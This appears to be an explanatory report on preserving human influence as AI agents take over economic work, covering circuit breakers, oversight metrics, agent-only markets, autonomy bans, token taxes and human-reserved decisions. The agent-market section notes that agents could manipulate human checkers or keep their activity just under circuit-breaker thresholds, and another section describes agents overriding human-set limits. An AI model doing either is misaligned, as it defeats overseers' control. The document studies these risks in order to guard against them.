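Circuit breakers protect financial markets without requiring proof of anyone's intent, by stopping trading automatically when prices move too far. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. If it reaches 20%, they close until the next day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, which the flash crash didn't reach.

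Regulators afterwards introduced price limits for individual shares. Exchanges now prevent trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. For many large companies, the band is 5% either side during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, shares that had just cost $40 could not suddenly sell for a cent.

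Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look erroneous before they reach the market, and the chief executive must certify the controls each year. Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty for breaking this rule in its 2012 failure. The EU requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. These rules are more demanding than a duty to appoint an overseer, because the controls must work even if nobody is watching.

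Circuit breakers can also make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its stock markets after a 7% fall. It closed them twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators suspended it that week.

Better Markets warns that agents may act a thousand times faster than the mechanisms meant to halt them. This is too pessimistic for shares, since the exchange's computers trigger the halts and the flash crash reversed after a five-second pause. The concern is more serious for bank deposits, which have no such automatic halt. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion in one day in March 2023 and had asked for roughly $100 billion more by the next morning. Those customers were people reading one another's messages. Agents that manage companies' cash, many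 running on the same few models, could all order withdrawals within seconds.

A bank could delay large withdrawals by agents, but customers who expected a delay would have a reason to leave earlier, as investors did in China. US banking regulators haven't yet addressed this problem in their guidance on model risk. They revised the guidance in April 2026, for the first time in 15 years, but left out agentic AI as too "novel and rapidly evolving".

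## Proposals for keeping human influence over the whole economy

Suppose 1,000 furniture makers each plan to replace their AI purchasing agents, if they have to switch them off, by hiring four experienced buyers from other companies within seven weeks. An auditor who examined one plan might well approve it. But suppose only 600 such buyers still work in the trade. If a fault in a widely used model makes every company switch off its agent in the same week, the companies will need 4,000. The plans could still fail even if each company's spending caps and reviewers work perfectly, because every plan depends on other companies having buyers to spare.

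Developers can do little about this kind of problem. Chin points out that the general abilities that let AI displace workers are the ones customers want, so most of the risk management has to happen later, as society adopts the technology. Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses into four groups: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems rather than single agents. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

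### Measuring human influence

One measure that Kulveit and colleagues suggest is the scale of unsupervised AI spending. The furniture maker could calculate its unsupervised share from its payment records. If its agent spends $100,000 a month, $90,000 of it without anyone's approval, the share is 90%. The company could cut that to zero by making an employee click "approve" on every payment, so the figure means little without some measure of how well people review the payments.

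An obvious measure of oversight is how often reviewers overrule the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing this rate with the agent's measured error rate, since someone who never overrules an agent that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing. But the two rates can match even when the reviewer misses most of the errors. If 20 of 1,000 orders are bad and the buyer rejects 20, of which only four are bad, both rates are 2%, but 16 bad orders go through. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

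*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, suggests planting errors to expose buyers like this one. A reply to the post notes that such tests mostly cover failures somebody expected. They also miss reviewers who spot a problem but keep quiet, for example because they fear liability.

The time people would need to take over from the agent is harder to measure. A drill can show how quickly a company can stop its agent, but the furniture maker could do that in a minute and still wait 26 weeks for competent buyers. Air traffic control is a better model. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), many air traffic control organisations have basic backup systems that do just enough to land every aircraft safely. The furniture maker could have its staff buy the most essential parts without the agent for one day each quarter. Some orders would be late, but the exercise would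 show whether anyone still knew how to do the buying.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a more general measure, based on which groups can settle a decision if their members agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members can settle a matter. If all five are people, there are ten all-human groups of three. If agents replace two of them, only one such group remains. Replacing a third person changes just one more seat, but it matters most because the three agents can then settle every matter themselves, and the two remaining people need an agent's vote to decide anything.

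Moon and Boudreaux also warn about agenda control, which votes don't capture. If an agent narrows a list of forty suppliers to two before an all-human committee votes, the agent has made most of the decision.

A company can collect such figures by itself. National figures would need a statistics office to define them and companies to report them, and some companies would probably regard their level of automation as a trade secret. Measures of adoption are also hard to interpret. A programmer who has AI write all their code may have gained or lost influence, and the measure would be the same either way.

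There are early attempts to measure AI influence and human oversight. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that gathers indicators for the economy, culture and society. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found users who apparently followed complete AI-written scripts for personal decisions. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in data from user feedback, but the study couldn't establish why. For agents at work, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the MAP study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. People evidently still intervene often in most of these systems, though the figure doesn't measure how carefully they check the work.

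### Separate markets for agents

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that accepts the cost alone may fall behind countries that don't. Both problems affect proposals to give agents a market of their own.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use "permeability" to mean how easily events in the agents' markets affect the human economy, and vice versa. They think the world is drifting towards a vast, highly permeable agent economy that nobody designed. One alternative is to give agents their own currency and have people oversee its exchange for ordinary money. The furniture maker might buy $500 of credits for its agent to spend on price data and other agents' services. If a chain reaction made the credits worthless, the company would lose the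 $500 but not the rest of the money in its bank account.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from much the same group at Google DeepMind, adds detail. It would admit only agents with a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. Agents would get outside data through approved channels, and a person would check their payments and messages before these reached the real world. Agents taking on risky tasks would deposit a bond and lose it if they misbehaved. If activity surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow the fastest agents or, in the worst case, pause everything non-essential.

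A small tax on each message between agents would discourage them from flooding the market with messages. At a tenth of a cent per message, a 30-message negotiation would cost three cents, while a million probing messages would cost $1,000. The tax would also make honest searches for a better price slightly more expensive.

Wherever the market is useful, its problems can spread to the real economy. The furniture maker wants real hinges, so a deal between agents eventually has to become a real contract, and a bad deal can become one too. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They accept that agents could produce more requests than human checkers can handle, or manipulate the checkers. Agents might also learn to keep their activity just below the level that trips a circuit breaker, so the group suggests hiding the exact thresholds. Credits only insulate a company that treats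 them as expendable. If the company borrowed real money against them, a crash inside the market would affect its bank.

A company or a government could set up such a market, but neither could make the whole agent economy less permeable on its own. If safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, the hinge supplier may prefer to trade outside the market. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more, which works only if customers care about it. The market would also need a central body to run its registry and emergency stop, and whoever captured that body would control both.

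The group says that many of these measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. *GHIssuemarket* (2024) built a small sealed market where software agents can trade over a test payment network, without real money. Project Deal was more realistic in that it used real goods, and its budgets limited the 69 participants' total cash spending to $6,900. But it took place inside one company and gave nobody a reason to trade elsewhere, so it did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is what happens when participants do have such a reason.

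### A ban on fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose building the most autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, it chooses between set paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set, which could let it override human control. They found that risks to people grow with autonomy, and saw no clear benefit in the top level that would justify the risks. They favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

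One example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

How disruptive a ban would be depends on how the law defines full autonomy. A law covering every agent that writes and runs code would include the tools that now produce most of Google DeepMind's production code. If it covered only agents that do so without preset limits, developers could comply by setting very loose ones. Either version would be hard to enforce. The paper's example of a fully autonomous agent has just two commands, one to create code and one to run it, and anyone with a downloadable model could write something similar. A ban would therefore need the support of many governments as well as the large developers.

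Some supporters of full autonomy argue that it is part of artificial general intelligence, which could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. At least for gradual loss of control, a more damaging objection is that the ban covers the wrong agents. The furniture maker's purchasing agent uses only tools that people gave it, so it would remain legal, and the company could still lose all its purchasing staff.

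Voluntary restraint has a discouraging record. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, because such an agent could drain a bank account. By July 2026 agents were buying goods through Visa within limits set by cardholders. Companies had loosened their stricter position to roughly the semi-autonomous one that the paper recommends.

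### Taxes on automation

Taxes could make replacing people less profitable without banning it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued for such taxes in an August 2026 essay. Fortune (2026) quotes his reasoning that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the price of a robot immediately. He would tax robots and tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and that developers commonly charge for. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposes the tax.

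*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. A bill in the US Congress would tax tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

A moderate tax may change little where agents are much cheaper than people. The furniture maker's agent costs $20,000 a year, while its four buyers would cost $240,000. A 50% tax would raise the agent's cost to $30,000, and the tax would have to be 1,100% to make the agent as expensive as the buyers. Gates himself expects a tax to slow the move away from human labour only "a little". A tax could matter more in jobs where people and agents cost nearly the same.

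A token tax also doesn't distinguish between supervised and unsupervised agents. The furniture maker would pay the same tax on an order whether or not a buyer checked it, and would pay more if it used a second model as an automated check. Cutting payroll taxes would make human review cheaper, but not by much. If the buyer's $30 an hour includes the usual US employer's payroll tax of 7.65%, abolishing that tax would cut the cost of a three-minute check from $1.50 to about $1.39. In the original example the check saves only $1.00, so the company would still drop it.

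Anil Gupta of the University of Maryland objects that hiring data show no disruption from AI, and he would prefer a four-day week if AI does displace workers (*Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings*, Smith School, 2026). Evidence on young workers is less reassuring, but it is mixed enough that legislators could reasonably disagree about how urgent the problem is. National legislatures can pass such taxes alone, though companies might then run their agents abroad.

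The nearest existing taxes are local. Chicago already taxes cloud computing, according to the Chinese-language news report *抗衡AI取代人力 美國政界學界倡議徵稅方案* (方, 2026). Chicago's example can show whether a city is able to collect such a tax, but it did not test ways to keep people involved in decisions.

### Jobs and decisions reserved for people

Gates also suggests setting aside some "Human Reserved" work for people. He told interviewers that at most 40% of jobs could realistically qualify, according to The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*. He would rely on taxes rather than prohibition. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) adds that society might phase AI into other occupations over years or decades, and raises the question of who would decide which jobs qualify. Countries would probably choose differently. In The National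 (2026), Gates says some might insist on human carers for the elderly, while Japan, which is short of young workers, might welcome robots.

Reserving jobs for people doesn't necessarily give them influence. New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, which keeps attendants employed but gives them no say in the oil business. Moon and Boudreaux address influence more directly by proposing a minimum human presence in the groups that can settle high-stakes decisions, for example in government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure.

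A legal requirement can also solve a problem that companies can't solve individually. Keeping one practised buyer costs the furniture maker, on average, $35,000 a year more than it saves. If the law made all 1,000 furniture makers keep one, the net cost would be about $35 million a year. But no company would lose business to a domestic rival that didn't keep a buyer, and the trade would still have 1,000 buyers when a widely used model failed. Foreign competitors without the rule would have an advantage, so the country might need its trade partners to adopt it too.

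But the buyer could easily become a formality. Sahoo argues that delegation erodes the skills and institutions that procedures for contesting AI decisions depend on, so these procedures are least useful when people need them most. Incentives make this worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes research showing that workers put less effort into finding relevant information when an AI usually makes the decision. The same research suggests that an organisation can sometimes do better by letting a person decide, even if the AI predicts more accurately, because the person then has a reason to look for information the AI lacks.

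This favours reserving whole decisions for people, rather than just approvals. A buyer who chooses the suppliers for a tenth of the company's orders has to know the market, while one who signs off all the agent's choices may not. Sahoo likewise wants people to deliberate on some important public decisions without relying on an AI's recommendation, because he thinks they lose the ability if they don't use it. He accepts that this would be slower. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds practical conditions, including training on cases where the system is known to be wrong and no career penalty for overruling it. Laws that require company directors to be human already reserve a role for people, but that role can also become a formality.

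### Stronger institutions and better goals for AI

Kulveit and colleagues would also give people better means of influence, such as faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and laws that people can understand without AI. They suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests as quickly as other agents operate. A delegate might help a citizen respond to a 2,000-page budget, but the citizen would then depend on another agent whose work is hard to judge.

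AI agents acting for people could also widen inequality, since people with stronger models tend to get better deals. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving each user's agents an equal amount of currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The aim is that nobody would prefer someone else's share. The paper acknowledges that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly with the same money. People without agents would need separate protection, and governments or platforms would have to agree on what counts as fair.

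Kulveit and colleagues warn that faster democracy, by making the state respond more directly to voters, would also leave it more exposed if AI changes the culture in harmful ways. They therefore call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. They say the field still lacks a convincing picture of what success would look like.

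*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests giving AI systems the goal of increasing people's power, defined as their ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and spreading it fairly across people and over time. With this goal, the purchasing agent might count the loss of the company's last buyer as a harm, even if employing the buyer cost more than it was expected to save. But developers would have to agree to build agents that sometimes put this goal ahead of their customers' profits, and customers might choose more obedient ones.

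The definition of power is also open to dispute. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes an imaginary AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person could in theory achieve almost anything, but wouldn't know how. The proposal's analysis found some less desirable incentives, and it did not examine people's power over one another, which matters a great deal in an economy. Simulated economies like those described in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) could test such goals, along with taxes and market rules, before anyone relies on them. The simulations' results would depend on how well the simulated companies and voters resembled real ones.
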